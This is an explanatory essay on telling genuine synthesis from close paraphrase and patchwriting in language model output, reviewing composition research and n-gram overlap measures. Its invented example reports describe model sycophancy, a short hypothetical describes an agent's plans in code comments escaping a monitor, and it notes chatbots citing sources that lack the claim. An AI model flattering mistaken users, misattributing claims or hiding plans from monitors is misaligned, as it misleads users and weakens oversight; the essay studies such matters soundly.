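# Telling genuine synthesis from close paraphrase in language model outputs

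## Patchwriting, paraphrase, summary and synthesis

Language models do much of their writing from sources. A user gives a model a stack of papers, or lets it search for some, and asks what they show when taken together. The model usually returns a well-written argument with citations, but readers can rarely tell from the prose alone whether it worked something out from the papers or restated what they already contained. Anyone relying on the argument needs to know which, because a restated argument has only as much support as its source, while one the model worked out may be new but may also be wrong in a way that none of the sources is.

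Writing teachers met this problem earlier, in student papers. The largest study of it was the Citation Project, which examined papers by 174 first-year students at sixteen US colleges and universities. Its coders, who taught writing themselves, read each cited source and classified how the student had used it. Jamieson (2018), in *The Evolution of the Citation Project*, recalled that coders at first tended to mistake lightly altered copying for honest rewording when a paper read well overall, and to make the opposite mistake when the prose was weak. She attributed both errors to the halo effect, in which one impression of a thing colours the judgement of its other features. Unlike the coders, people who read model output often have no source open, and the prose is seldom weak enough to make them suspicious, so they probably err mostly by giving too much credit.

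### Patchwriting and its neighbours

Rebecca Moore Howard, a composition researcher, found lightly altered copying in the work of her own first-year students in 1986 and named it patchwriting in *A Plagiarism Pentimento* (1992). (The journal dates the volume 1992, but most later writers cite the article as 1993.) She defined it as copying from a source and then deleting some words, altering the grammar, or swapping in synonyms one for one.

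Purdue OWL's *Handout*, from Purdue University's writing lab, reprints one of her examples, by a student new to theories of mythology. In the source, a book by Davidson, one kind of myth is a "spoken word which accompanied the performance" of important religious rituals. The student wrote of myths illustrated through "spoken words but are also accompanied by the performance of religious ceremonies". The student changed "rituals" to "ceremonies" and dropped some phrases, but kept the structure of the second half of Davidson's sentence. Despite staying close to the wording, the student also changed the meaning, because Davidson's myth *is* the spoken word and the student's is a concept that spoken words illustrate.

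The student mentioned Davidson by name, so he was hardly hiding his source. In *Rethinking the relationship between plagiarism and academic integrity*, Jamieson and Howard (2019) treat patchwriting as failed paraphrase or summary and want teachers to correct it as bad writing, though others consider it misconduct.

The Citation Project had trouble using Howard's definition. Words such as "copying" and "plugging in" describe what a writer did and hint at why, and coders who read them started judging the students. The project therefore switched to describing only the text, and defined a patchwritten passage as one that stays close to the language of its source. This change makes the categories usable for language models, because anyone can apply them by comparing two passages. Nobody can watch a model decide to swap a synonym, and it is unclear what its intentions would be.

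The working definitions have more than one version. Jamieson (2013), in *Reading and Engaging Sources*, set no numerical limit on how much language a paraphrase may share with its source. Serviss, in *Using Citation Analysis Heuristics to Prepare TAs Across the Disciplines*, reported a later version as the project's final one, and it sets the limit at 20%.

| Category | Jamieson, 2013 | Version in Serviss |
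|---|---|---|
| Copying | Exact reproduction of the source, with or without quotation marks | Reproduction in a stand-alone sentence, with or without quotation marks; small transcription errors allowed |
| Patchwriting | Partial restatement of a phrase, clause or one or more sentences, close to the source's language or syntax | The same, without the word "partial" |
| Paraphrase | Restatement of a passage in fresh language; keywords may stay | Restatement of a phrase, clause or one to two sentences, with at most 20% of the source's language |
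| Summary | Restatement in fresh language of the main points of at least three consecutive sentences, cut by at least half | The same for three or more sentences or an entire text, with at most 20% of the source's language |

Articles, prepositions, proper names, technical terms and other keywords do not count towards the 20% limit, and neither do accurate synonyms. A word with a changed ending, such as a verb in a new tense, does count. Santa Clara University's *Citation Terminology*, a page for students, gives the limit without any of these exemptions. The threshold for summary has also changed, but Brier (2023), in *Patchwriting and Summary*, a librarian's handout, keeps an older rule that a summary must cover at least a paragraph. His example reduces the 266 words of the Gettysburg Address to two sentences totalling 36 words, which say that the war tests the country's founding principles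 and that pursuing it honours the men who died. Jamieson (2015), in *Is It Plagiarism or Patchwriting?*, conceded that the definition of patchwriting "is not fixed".

Trained people also disagree about where the line falls. Serviss asked ten graduate students to code 86 citations in their own academic papers, and two experienced coders then coded the same pages. Both groups counted 52 marked quotations and seven summaries. The students classed the remaining 27 citations as paraphrase, while the experienced coders classed 13 as paraphrase and 14 as patchwriting. The students had a motive to judge their own work leniently, so the result doesn't cleanly measure how hard the task is. Still, the two groups' totals differ only in how they divide paraphrase from patchwriting, which is where one would expect fluent text to be hard to classify.

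### How much can survive a rewording

A worked example in Jamieson's 2013 article shows how to tell these kinds of writing apart. A student was writing from a web page about cannabis research, published by a group that campaigns to reform marijuana laws. The student's version of one 41-word sentence reproduces 27 of the words exactly and three more with changed endings, such as "spreading" for "spread". Another six words are synonyms or near-synonyms, such as "increasing amount" for "growing body". The student keeps the information in the same order and adds nothing to it.

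Jamieson classed this as patchwriting, and few readers who compared the two texts would disagree. Yet only three strings of four or more consecutive words are copied, so a reader looking for long copied runs could easily take the rest for the student's own prose. Automatic measures based on such runs have the same weakness. The passage would almost certainly not count as paraphrase under the later definition either. Twenty per cent of its 41 words is about eight, so 22 of the 30 copied or altered words would have to be exempt as keywords, which would require a very broad view of what counts as a keyword.

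The same student also wrote a proper paraphrase from the same web page. She merged two sentences into one, reused mostly terms that are hard to replace ("journal article", "scientific"), and reported "evidence of a jump in interest" in cannabis research between 1996 and 2008. Jamieson credited her with interpreting the source and seeing what its data meant. The coding scheme has no category for that kind of interpretation, so coders would have classified the passage as paraphrase whether she had inferred the point from the figures or found it stated on the page.

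### Synthesis

All of these categories describe how a passage relates to a single source, even if the passage summarizes a whole book. The coder compares a sentence in the paper with a sentence or page in the cited text, checking how similar the wording is and, for summary, how much shorter the new version is. A student could paraphrase ten sources correctly without ever mentioning how any of them bears on the others.

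Synthesis means combining several sources to state a relation or conclusion found in none of them alone. Howard came close to this idea in the policy that Purdue OWL reprints, where she suggested thinking of creativity as "fresh combinations made from existing sources" or fresh implications for existing material.

Suppose one report finds that a monitoring program skips the comments in computer code, which are notes for human readers that the computer ignores. A second report finds that an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, writes its plans in such comments. A text that restates both findings in fresh words consists of two paraphrases. If the text also concludes that the monitor will miss this agent's plans, and neither report made that connection, it contains a synthesis. Synthesis in this sense need not be deep, and most people who had read both reports could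 draw this conclusion. It need not even be correct, since a mistaken connection between two sources is also one that neither of them contains.

Close paraphrase, in contrast to synthesis, restates a source without adding a claim or connection, however new the wording. Writing teachers often use the term for wording that is too similar to the original, but for models the similarity that matters is in content. Patchwriting is close paraphrase that also stays close to the source's wording. A faithful summary adds no claim either, but it leaves out more of the source.

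The Citation Project could not have counted syntheses. Before coding began, a researcher drew a box around the material that the student had cited, and the coders ignored everything outside the boxes. Jamieson recorded this rule in her notebook under the heading "No Hunting", because some coders had been spending hours searching the web for plagiarism that they could not find. The rule was sensible for a study of cited material, but a conclusion that a student draws from two sources is the student's own and often has no citation, so it tends to fall outside the boxes.

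### What a language model writes from

A language model is a program that continues text by computing how probable each possible next token is, where a token is a word or piece of a word. It picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats, often thousands of times. It produces quotations, paraphrases and original proofs through this same process, with no separate mode for copying or reasoning.

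The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, typically billions of numbers that its developers set by training. They run the model over a very large body of text, much of it web pages, books and computer code, and gradually adjust the parameters so that it predicts each next token better. Further rounds of training then reward helpful answers and correct solutions. The trained parameters hold a good deal of what the text contained, including some passages word for word, many facts, and ways of arguing. But they include no index of sources, so nobody can simply look up which documents a sentence written by the model came from.

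A model has two kinds of source. Supplied sources are the documents in its input, such as files the user attaches or pages a search returns. Anyone who keeps a copy can compare them with the output, much as the Citation Project's coders compared student papers with their sources. Training data is the text the model learned from. The model can draw on this text without showing or citing it, and outsiders usually cannot check, because most developers do not publish the data. When a developer does publish it, a search quickly finds matching phrases, but an argument that someone made in different words is much harder to find.

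Students too have a second kind of source, in everything they have read or heard, but the Citation Project could set that aside. This is harder with a model, because its training data covers so much of what people have written and may well include the supplied papers, along with reviews of them and arguments about them. A claim that appears in none of the supplied sources may look like synthesis and still come from a text in the training data.

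### Three separate questions

Whether the wording is new is the easiest question to check against supplied sources, but the answer settles little else. If a model produced Brier's two sentences on the Gettysburg Address, it would be expressing Lincoln's ideas in largely new wording.

A passage can also contain a new idea even when most of its words are copied. Suppose a model quotes a thirty-word sentence from each of the two reports about the monitor and the agent, then adds "so the monitor will miss this agent's plans". Sixty of the 68 words are copied, about 88%, so judged by a count of shared words, the passage would look like little more than copying. But the last eight words state something that neither report contained. Whether an idea is new also depends on what it is compared with. It can be new to the supplied sources but already present in the training data, or absent from both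 but familiar to specialists who never wrote it down.

A model can reach a conclusion by inference or by recall, which means producing an answer or argument that its training data already contained. Suppose two models receive the two reports and both write, in identical words, that the monitor will miss the plans. One reproduced the point from a blog post in its training data, while the other had seen nothing of the kind and put the two findings together. The second model made a real inference even though the blogger got there first, just as a child who works out for herself that there are infinitely many primes has inferred something that Euclid already knew. Models probably often do both, recalling a general pattern of argument and inferring how it applies to the documents at hand. Because the two outputs are identical, telling the models apart would require knowing what their training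 data contained, or altering one of the reports and seeing whether the conclusion changed with it.

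## How people write from sources

Composition researchers have counted how often students quote, reword and summarize their sources, which gives a baseline for ordinary human writing. But these counts hardly cover synthesis. Synthesis is covered by theories of how people build an argument from their reading, and by a smaller group of studies on what each citation is used for.

### What students do with a source

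*Writing from Sources, Writing from Sentences* (Howard, Serviss and Rodrigue, 2010) reports a pilot study of 18 papers that students wrote for a composition course at one private university. The researchers recorded which kinds of source use each paper contained, but not how often each kind occurred. Sixteen papers contained patchwriting, but none contained a summary, even though restating a single paragraph would have counted as one. The students had worked from individual sentences instead. This habit, the researchers noted, keeps a writer close to the source's language and does not require her to understand the source.

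Papers from one university may only reflect how that university teaches, so the Citation Project repeated the exercise with sixteen. To keep the colleges comparable, the researchers coded 50 pages of student writing from each. They usually skipped a paper's opening page, because students cite less there. They then retrieved the 930 sources and classified all 1,911 citations. Jamieson published the totals in her 2013 article:

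| Type of source use | Citations | Share of citations | Papers with at least one (of 174) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked quotation | 793 | 41.5% | 159 (91.4%) |
| Paraphrase | 609 | 31.9% | 135 (77.6%) |
| Patchwriting | 306 | 16.0% | 91 (52.3%) |
| Summary | 120 | 6.3% | 71 (40.8%) |
| Copying without quotation marks | 83 | 4.3% | 33 (19.0%) |

Two coders read most of the papers and settled their differences before entering a result, so the project has no figure for how often they disagreed. Jamieson does report strong agreement when the lead researchers recoded a random sample. The missing figure matters most for the distinction between paraphrase and patchwriting, on which Serviss's coders later differed widely. The combined share of the two, about 48%, is probably more reliable than the split between them.

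Jamieson's headline finding is that students worked from only one or two sentences in 94% of their citations. She apparently subtracted the 6.3% of citations that were summaries, which have to cover at least three consecutive sentences, and treated the rest as work from one or two sentences. But a quotation can also run to three sentences, and so can a patchwritten passage under the project's own definition. The true share is probably somewhat lower, though I doubt the correction would change the overall finding much.

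Students also cited mostly the early pages of their sources. About 46% of the citations were to a source's first page and 77% to its first three, and more than half of the sources appeared only once in the coded pages. Jamieson took this as a sign that many students had not read far. The evidence is suggestive at best, because abstracts and main claims tend to appear on the first pages, experienced scholars cite those pages too, as she acknowledged, and a short web page has few later pages to cite.

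For anyone judging finished prose, the most important result is that patchwriting and paraphrase often appeared together, so patchwriting did not identify a separate group of weak writers. The totals in the table alone imply that at least 52 of the 91 papers with patchwriting also contained paraphrase. Jamieson's 2018 chapter put the number at 88, but her 2013 article mentions seven papers that had patchwriting but neither paraphrase nor summary, so the two cannot both be exactly right. Either way, students often moved back and forth between patchwriting and paraphrase within a paragraph, working from the same source and citing it in the same way.

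Jamieson observed that most readers would take such a paragraph for paraphrase or summary throughout. Without the source, they have little to go on, because the patchwritten sentence carries the same kind of citation as its neighbours and may read just as well. Readers of chatbot text have a similar problem with the opposite fault, text that strays too far from its source. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* describes encyclopedic text in which chatbots cite a source for each claim, but the source frequently does not contain the claim. Readers have to open the source to find this out.

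### Hard texts and distorted meanings

An experiment by the psychologist Miguel Roig suggests why one student might do both. In *When college students' attempts at paraphrasing become instances of potential plagiarism* (1999), Roig gave undergraduates a two-sentence paragraph from a journal article and asked them to paraphrase it as well as they could. He counted wording as plagiarized if a student copied five or more consecutive words. Between 41% and 68% of the paraphrases were plagiarized to some degree. Jamieson adds that the 196 students had been explicitly told to avoid plagiarism and knew they were taking part in research, so few of them can have been plagiarizing deliberately.

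Roig then gave a similar paragraph from an easier textbook to another group of undergraduates. The share of paraphrases with copied strings fell to between 9% and 19%, but 50% still distorted the paragraph's meaning, slightly or seriously, compared with about 52% for the hard paragraph. Different students worked on different texts, so this is not a strict test of difficulty, but the drop in copying fits the idea that people stay closer to a source's words when they find the text hard. The results also mean that fresh wording is poor evidence of understanding, because students with the easier text copied far less but misreported it about as often.

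In an older study that Jamieson describes, Carol Sherrard had ten undergraduates write 33 summaries and traced each summary sentence back to the original. Students most often turned one source sentence into one summary sentence. When they merged two sentences, the two were usually next to each other in the source. If people seldom combine points from different parts of one text, they presumably combine points from different authors even less often unless prompted.

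### The replication of 2025–26

All these students wrote before anyone could ask a chatbot for a draft. A team at the University of California, Davis, is now repeating the Citation Project to see what has changed. The team collected writing from 18 sections of required courses in California in autumn 2025 and picked 20 papers for a pilot (Castellon, Hernandez and colleagues, *Citation Project Replication (2025-2026)*). The programme for CCCC (2026), the annual US conference of college writing teachers, lists a March session at which the team would share initial findings and new coding elements for current technology.

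Neither the programme nor the project page gives any figures, and 20 papers could yield only rough ones. The team also faces a difficulty that the original researchers did not have, because a reworded sentence in a 2025 paper may be a model's work and not the student's. The older papers may therefore remain the better sample of how people write unaided. (Castellon and colleagues date them to 2006–2009 and Jamieson to 2009 and 2010, but chatbots that could write a paper came much later in any case.)

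### A stage of learning or an offence

Jamieson quotes Howard's description of patchwriting as "a healthy effort to gain membership in a new culture". On this view, newcomers to a field borrow the experts' phrasing while they learn its vocabulary. The statistician Gelman (2014) discussed one such newcomer on his blog, a second-language student on a business course named Diana. Her teacher's feedback became more positive after she began to repeat words and phrases from her sources. Gelman thought this could be a great way for her to move towards writing on her own, if she did it right.

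The counts give Howard some support. If half of all first-year papers contain patchwriting, and most of their writers can also paraphrase, deliberate fraud probably doesn't explain most of it. Some of her supporters also point out that the students named their sources, but this was guaranteed because the Citation Project coded only cited material. Its data cannot show how many other students patchwrote without naming a source.

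It is less clear whether patchwriting is a *stage*, since none of these studies followed students over time. Jamieson reports a later experiment in which Roig asked psychology professors to summarize a difficult text from outside their field, and 22% of them patchwrote. These professors had long since joined the academic culture, so their results make patchwriting look more like something writers of any age resort to when a text is too hard for them. This is compatible with Howard's own account, which attributed patchwriting to "writers in difficulty" as well as to beginners.

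Roig takes a stricter line on what is acceptable. His guide on the website of the US Office of Research Integrity, *Avoiding plagiarism, self-plagiarism, and other questionable writing practices*, quotes a writing manual that counts wording too close to the source as plagiarism even when the writer credits the author. The wording is too close if a reader comparing the two texts side by side could see that the writer needed the source beside her. Muhlenberg College's *Inappropriate Paraphrasing*, which advises psychology students, gives a reason. A citation credits someone with the idea, but readers still assume that the writer composed the sentences, so a patchwriter takes credit for someone else's prose.

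Poynter (2012), a journalism institute, described patchwriting as not quite plagiarism but not original writing either, in a discussion of a writer fired by the *Columbia Spectator*, a student newspaper. According to NASW (2012), the US association of science writers, Poynter's Kelly McBride called the practice intellectual dishonesty and a sign that the writer "is not actually thinking for herself".

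Universities often respond to patchwriting with both punishment and teaching. Gardiner explains that teachers at the University of Alabama's College of Arts and Sciences must report suspected patchwriting in graded papers to misconduct monitors, but a coordinator can give remedial help to students who did it by accident. Most of the sixteen colleges in the Citation Project also treated patchwriting as a violation of some kind. If they had enforced their rules consistently, about half of the students in the sample would have faced proceedings.

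Readers' expectations seem to me a stronger argument against patchwriting than McBride's charge, which depends on the writer's state of mind. Paragraphs that mix interpretation with patchwriting make that charge doubtful, because a student who interprets a source correctly in one sentence has probably not stopped thinking when she patchwrites the next. The dispute about honesty mostly does not apply to language models, but readers have the same expectations of their output.

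### From restating to arguing

The best-known psychological account of how writers go beyond restating comes from Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia, who distinguished knowledge telling from knowledge transforming. In knowledge telling, a writer sets down what she already knows without altering it or planning much. In knowledge transforming, she goes back and forth between working out what is true of the subject and working out what the text has to do for its readers. For example, she may notice while trying to persuade a sceptic that her claim holds only under certain conditions, and so change what she believes as well as what she writes.

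*Rhetorically-grounded Paraphrasing Instruction* (2020) applies the distinction to sources. Knowledge telling then means retelling other people's ideas without interpretation, and knowledge transforming means giving a source a new role in one's own argument or adding some insight to it. The article's main example is a model paraphrase that Purdue's writing lab offered to students. The original paragraph describes the 1920s, and the article numbers its six ideas. The paraphrase changes the wording and swaps each pair of neighbouring ideas, so they come in the order 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5. The content is nearly the same, so the article classifies the paraphrase as pure knowledge telling.

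Knowledge transforming in this sense is broader than synthesis. One of the article's examples restates "27% of Americans have experienced workplace bullying" as one in four having suffered abusive conduct at work. This changes the emphasis but adds no claim, so it is still a close paraphrase. In another example, the writer questions a definition of bullying as "health harming" behaviour by asking whether a brief rise in blood pressure after an unpleasant conversation would qualify. This adds a point, but about a single source, so it is not synthesis.

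Nancy Nelson Spivey called writing from several sources discourse synthesis, and her theory divides it into three operations. Writers select content from the texts, organize it in a structure of their own, and connect it using inferences and what they already know. A writer can select and organize well but connect very little. For example, many literature reviews sort their papers neatly by theme, but each sentence restates one paper.

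Margaret Kantz, a composition researcher, illustrated this difficulty in 1990 with an imaginary student named Shirley. As Jamieson recounts it, Shirley can summarize accurately and make original connections among ideas, but she has trouble using her sources as evidence for an argument. She finds it easier to string together paraphrases of what she found, without comment. Kantz wanted students like her to ask who wrote a source, for which audience, and with what motives or biases. These questions can help a student see that two writers disagree, which a student who reads both sources as lists of facts may miss. Jamieson came to suspect that there was never a student like Shirley, because the students in the Citation Project could not reliably summarize, a skill Kantz had taken for granted.

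Mary Lynch Kennedy had watched students write from sources a few years earlier. The three fluent readers in her study put their sources aside before they wrote. The less fluent ones kept returning to the sources as they wrote and took material directly from them. One of these, Dave, strung together ideas from the articles, and Kennedy concluded that his goal was simply to include something from every article.

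### What each citation is for

Other researchers classify how a text uses its sources, rather than studying the writer's thinking. Joseph Bizup's scheme, BEAM, has four roles. A writer can take a source's claims as established facts (background), analyse the source itself (exhibit), agree or argue with its claims (argument), or borrow a concept or procedure from it (method). In a paper on student writing, the Citation Project's totals might serve as background, one student's paragraph as an exhibit, McBride's charge as an argument and Roig's five-word criterion as a method. The scheme can help readers spot papers that use every source as background, as Dave's essay probably did. But it isn't enough to determine whether a text contains synthesis, because a writer can draw a new conclusion from two background facts.

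*Tracking Citation Practices Across Disciplines* (Kane, 2025) reviews earlier attempts to count the roles citations play. Bojana Petrić sorted the citations in master's theses into nine functions, one of which was establishing links between sources. Most of the citations only attributed information to a source, especially in the lowest-scoring theses. When Lee, Hitchcock and Casal applied some of her categories to first-year students' writing in a second language, 87.4% of citations were attributions and only 1.2% linked sources. The 1.2% figure is perhaps the nearest thing to a count of synthesis in student writing, but it may well be too low because students' own conclusions often carry no citation.

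Kane trained three computer programs to do this kind of coding, using 12,148 sentences that people had coded by hand. Three of the labels describe what a sentence does with a source: report it with little change, transform it by interpreting or extending it for the writer's own argument, or evaluate its merits. A fourth label covers sentences without a citation. The best program used SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific papers, and agreed with the human coders 86.8% of the time. A program using the newer Qwen3 model reached 73.2%, and one that relied on word frequencies reached 69.9%.

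Kane then ran the best program on 98 English and 67 biology papers by students at the University of Michigan. It labelled about 62% of the sentences in the English papers as transforming, compared with about 12% in biology. This difference doesn't show that the English students synthesized five times as much, because Kane's transforming category also includes paraphrase. The program also classifies the student's sentence without comparing it with the source, so its labels don't show whether an interpretation is the student's own. The accuracy figure should be compared with a simple baseline. About 70% of the biology sentences cite nothing, so labelling every sentence "no citation" would match about 70% of the labels there.

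### Three invented reports

A small example makes the differences easier to see. It concerns sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with users even when they are wrong. Developers often train models on the ratings that people give to alternative replies, and a neutral question here is one in which the user expresses no opinion. The three reports and their findings are invented:

- Report A: "When users insisted on a wrong answer, the model agreed with them in 34% of conversations."
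- Report B: "Human raters preferred replies that agreed with the user, even when those replies contained factual errors."
- Report C: "After training on human ratings, the model agreed with mistaken users more often, but its accuracy on neutral questions did not change."

A patchwritten version changes a few words in each:

> When users insisted on an incorrect answer, the model agreed with them in 34% of chats (A). Human raters favoured replies that agreed with the user, even when those replies contained factual mistakes (B). After training on human ratings, the model agreed with mistaken users more often, but its accuracy on neutral questions stayed the same (C).

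A source-by-source version uses fresh language throughout:

> Report A finds that the model gives in about a third of the time to people who are sure of something false. Report B finds that people who score a chatbot's output tend to favour a response that sides with the person asking, even if it misinforms. Report C finds that learning from people's scores made the model defer more readily to people who are wrong, but that it does just as well as before when nobody pushes a view.

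A synthesized version draws a conclusion:

> The model probably learned some of its deference from its raters. They rewarded agreement even when it spread errors (B), and after training on their ratings the model agreed with mistaken users more often (C). It apparently lost no knowledge, because it answered neutral questions as accurately as before (C). So it could probably have given the right answer in some of the 34% of conversations where it accepts a wrong one (A), and teaching it more facts would do little to help.

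Several marks separate the three versions:

| Mark | Patchwritten | Source by source | Synthesized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Mostly the reports' own | New | New, with one string copied from C |
| Order of the reports | A, B, C | A, B, C | B, C, A, after an opening conclusion |
| Reports needed to support a statement | One | One | Two or three for the conclusions |
| Claims found in no report | None | None | The raters taught the model some of its deference; more facts would do little to help |
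| Effect of removing Report B | One sentence disappears | One sentence disappears | The explanation loses its main support |

Wording is a poor guide to whether a writer has synthesized sources. The synthesized version copies nine consecutive words from Report C, so Roig's criterion would count it as plagiarized to some degree, while the source-by-source version would pass. A writer can also easily reorder the reports without adding anything, as the paragraph on the 1920s shows, or put "moreover" and "consequently" between the source-by-source sentences without making any real connection.

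A sentence can mention all the sources without depending on any of them. Suppose the source-by-source version ended with "Together, these reports show that sycophancy is a complex problem". That sentence would fit just as well if Report C had found that training on ratings made the model *less* sycophantic, a result that would invalidate the synthesized conclusion.

The most important sign of synthesis is a specific claim that appears in none of the three reports, and a reader can only check for it by reading all of them. Such a claim also carries risks that restatement avoids. The synthesized version depends on the assumptions that the reports concern the same model and that the raters in Report B resemble the people whose ratings trained it. If the two groups had different tastes, the explanation could be wrong even if every sentence in the other two versions were accurate. It could also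 be wrong if the developers changed something else during the same round of training, such as how polite the model was.

### Inferring the process from the text

Bereiter and Scardamalia's theory and Spivey's three operations concern mental processes, while BEAM and Kane's categories describe the role of a source in the text. Petrić's citation functions fall somewhere in between, because she defined them as intentions that writers carry out, but a coder can only guess those intentions from the text. Saying that a model transforms knowledge in Bereiter and Scardamalia's sense would require knowing something about how it produced the text.

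Even with people, a finished text is weak evidence of how they wrote it. Writing guidance from the University of Hawaii describes "informed patchwriting", in which writers patch together a first draft quickly and paraphrase, summarize or quote properly when they revise. Leary says in *Composing the Anthology* that he often patchwrites, especially early on. If such writers revise thoroughly, their final papers may look just like those of Kennedy's fluent readers, who put their sources away before starting. A bad summary doesn't necessarily mean that the writer misunderstood the source, either. Jamieson cites Peter Winograd's finding that some students understand a text and still cannot condense it.

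One way to study how people write is the think-aloud protocol, in which they say what they are thinking as they work. Law (2026), in *College students are writing with AI*, used it in a pilot study of undergraduates at Kennesaw State University who had AI tools available. Her preliminary finding is that many of them negotiate when and how to use AI rather than simply letting it write for them. This would be hard to learn from the finished papers, where a sentence that a student argued over with a chatbot may look the same as one she pasted in.

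Teachers often use paraphrase to check understanding. One of the videos in *Rhetorically-grounded Paraphrasing Instruction* tells students that if they can't rephrase a text, they probably don't understand it yet. Roig's distorted paraphrases show that this check is unreliable even for people, and it is less reliable for language models because they can easily reword almost any sentence. A correct synthesis is better evidence of understanding, but it can also come from memory. The explanation in the synthesized version, that human raters teach models to be sycophantic, is well known in AI research, so it probably appeared many times in the training data of most current models.

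## Measuring copied and reworded text

The Citation Project's coders had to open every source, and trained readers still disagreed about where patchwriting ended and paraphrase began. A program can compare two texts in a fraction of a second and gives the same answer each time. Most research on copying by language models therefore starts by counting shared words, although these counts are easy to over-interpret.

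### Overlap with supplied sources

The usual unit is the n-gram, a run of n consecutive words or tokens. "The model agreed with them" contains four bigrams (n = 2), from "the model" to "with them", and three trigrams (n = 3). A program lists every n-gram in the output, looks each one up in the source, and reports the share that it did not find:

$$\text{share of new } n\text{-grams} = \frac{\text{number of } n\text{-grams in the output that never occur in the source}}{\text{number of } n\text{-grams in the output}}$$

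With n = 1, n-gram overlap only compares vocabulary. As n grows, accidental matches become rarer, so a match is better evidence that the writer took the phrase from the source.

Lyu and Ke (2025), in *Not too long do read*, used this measure on very short summaries of biomedical papers. They collected 35,626 summaries that researchers had written for annotated bibliographies, and had five models summarize the same papers' abstracts. Between 88% and 93% of the models' trigrams did not occur in the abstract, a high share, but below the researchers' 95%. The gap was wider for single words, with 33–40% new in the models' summaries and 46% in the researchers'.

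Most of the models far exceeded the requested length, which complicates the comparison, but Gemma 3 came close to the researchers' length and still used a smaller share of new words (35%). Some of the gap may have little to do with rewording. The researchers had presumably read the whole paper, not just the abstract, and opening a note with "This paper shows how" adds a few new words but no information.

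The share of new n-grams also depends on which n someone picks. Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, avoided the choice by cutting a summary into copied fragments of any length. Their program starts at the first word of the summary and finds the longest run beginning there that also occurs somewhere in the source. It records this run as a fragment and continues with the word after it. If even the first word does not occur in the source, the program counts that word as new and moves on to the next. The fragments yield two measures:

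$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{f \in F}|f| \qquad\qquad \text{density} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{f \in F}|f|^2$$

Here |S| is the number of words in the summary, F is the collection of fragments, and |f| is the number of words in one fragment. Coverage is the proportion of words that are copied. Density is the average length of the fragment that each word belongs to, with new words counting as zero.

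In Grusky and colleagues' example, a ten-word summary contains one fragment of three words and one of four, so its coverage is 7/10 = 0.7 and its density is (9 + 16)/10 = 2.5. Coverage would stay at 0.7, but density would fall to 0.7 if the seven words came from seven different places and rise to 4.9 if they formed one unbroken run.

*SCURank* (Wang, Lin and Kao, 2026) reports both measures for summaries of news articles. Human summaries had a coverage of 0.81 and a density of 2.07, and summaries by nine large models, including GPT-4o, averaged 0.83 and 2.70. The human summaries thus took about four words in five from the article, mostly in short runs, and the large models' summaries were similar. Small models trained on larger models' summaries copied much longer runs, with densities from about 6 to 18.

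### Scoring the three versions

The invented reports on sycophancy are short enough to score by hand. The figures below treat the three reports as one source, count trigrams only within sentences, and ignore capitals, punctuation, and attributions such as "(A)" and "Report A finds that".

| Measure | Patchwritten | Source by source | Synthesized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 54 | 68 | 79 |
| Coverage | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
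| Density | 11.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| New trigrams | 25% | 100% | 87% |

The measures easily detect the patchwritten version. It contains a 19-word run from Report C and a 12-word run from Report B, which together account for most of its density.

For anyone looking for synthesis, the other two versions come out in the wrong order. The source-by-source version adds nothing to the reports, yet it does not share a single trigram with them, and most of its copied words are ones like "the", "of" and "a". The synthesized version scores as more copied on every measure. (Its coverage is still far below that of the human news summaries, but a real article contains most of the common words in English, and the three reports have only 54 words between them.)

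Small wording changes can also move the scores a lot. Most of the synthesized version's density comes from one nine-word run shared with Report C. Replacing "mistaken" with "misguided" would break the run and lower the density from 1.6 to 1.0, with no real effect on the argument.

A synthesis can score much worse than this. The sentence "The model agreed with mistaken users more often because human raters preferred replies that agreed with the user" takes eight words from Report C and nine from Report B, so its coverage is 17/18, or 0.94, higher than the patchwritten version's. But the one new word, "because", adds a causal link that neither report contains. Grusky and colleagues noted that a summary can rearrange an article's words to convey ideas that are not in the article.

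Technical terms cause similar trouble, because careful writers do not reword them. The Citation Project exempted them from its 20% limit, but these programs do not. "Reinforcement learning from human feedback", the standard name for a way of training models on people's ratings, is five words long. One mention would be enough to fail Roig's five-word criterion and would add 25 to the sum used to calculate density. *PeerSum* (2022) suggests technical terms as one reason why meta-reviews, which sum up several reviews of a scientific paper, copied fewer words than other kinds of summary but in longer runs.

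### Searching the training data

Researchers can also check whether the n-grams in a model's output appear in its training data. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, illustrate the calculation with letters instead of words. Suppose the training data contains only "hello" and "world", and the model writes "lloyd". One of its five letters (y), two of its four pairs (oy and yd), two of its three triples, and both of its four-letter sequences are new. The share of new n-grams rises with n, so a percentage means little unless the reader knows which n was used.

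The share of new n-grams in a model's output means little without a human baseline. People routinely reuse word pairs that others have written, but they rarely reproduce a 20-word run by accident. If 5% of a model's bigrams are new, that could be a sign of heavy copying or it could be normal. Measuring human writing of the same kind against the same data would help show which.

McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021), in *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, used a set of analyses called RAVEN to measure how much of the text generated by GPT-2 and three smaller models was new, meaning absent from the training set. They gave each model the opening of a document it had not been trained on and compared its continuation with the real one. In text from the three smaller models, which were trained on Wikipedia articles, 2–3% of the bigrams were new, compared with 6% in the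 human text. For trigrams, the figures were 17–22% and 31%. Runs of more than six words were new more often in the models' text than in the human text, though GPT-2 occasionally reproduced training passages over 1,000 words long.

Merrill and colleagues found roughly the opposite for Pythia-12B, a larger model trained on the Pile, a public collection of 334 billion tokens. About 8% of its bigrams were new, compared with 5% in human text, but only 93% of its 10-grams were new, compared with 98% in human text. They suggest the size of the model and its training data may explain the disagreement.

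Differences in method may matter just as much. McCoy and colleagues let their models choose only among the 40 most likely next words, and Merrill and colleagues showed that such restrictions make the output less novel. The human baseline can also be faulty. A quarter of the Pile's test documents shared a run of 50 tokens with its training set, which should almost never happen by chance. Merrill and colleagues therefore used Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile was collected as their baseline. If the human text in McCoy and colleagues' study contained similar duplicates, the models would have looked more novel by comparison than they were.

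Long copied runs are often harmless, too. Many of the runs Pythia copied were software licences and standard code, which a programmer would also copy. One 64-token run from the Apache License appears about 45,000 times in the Pile.

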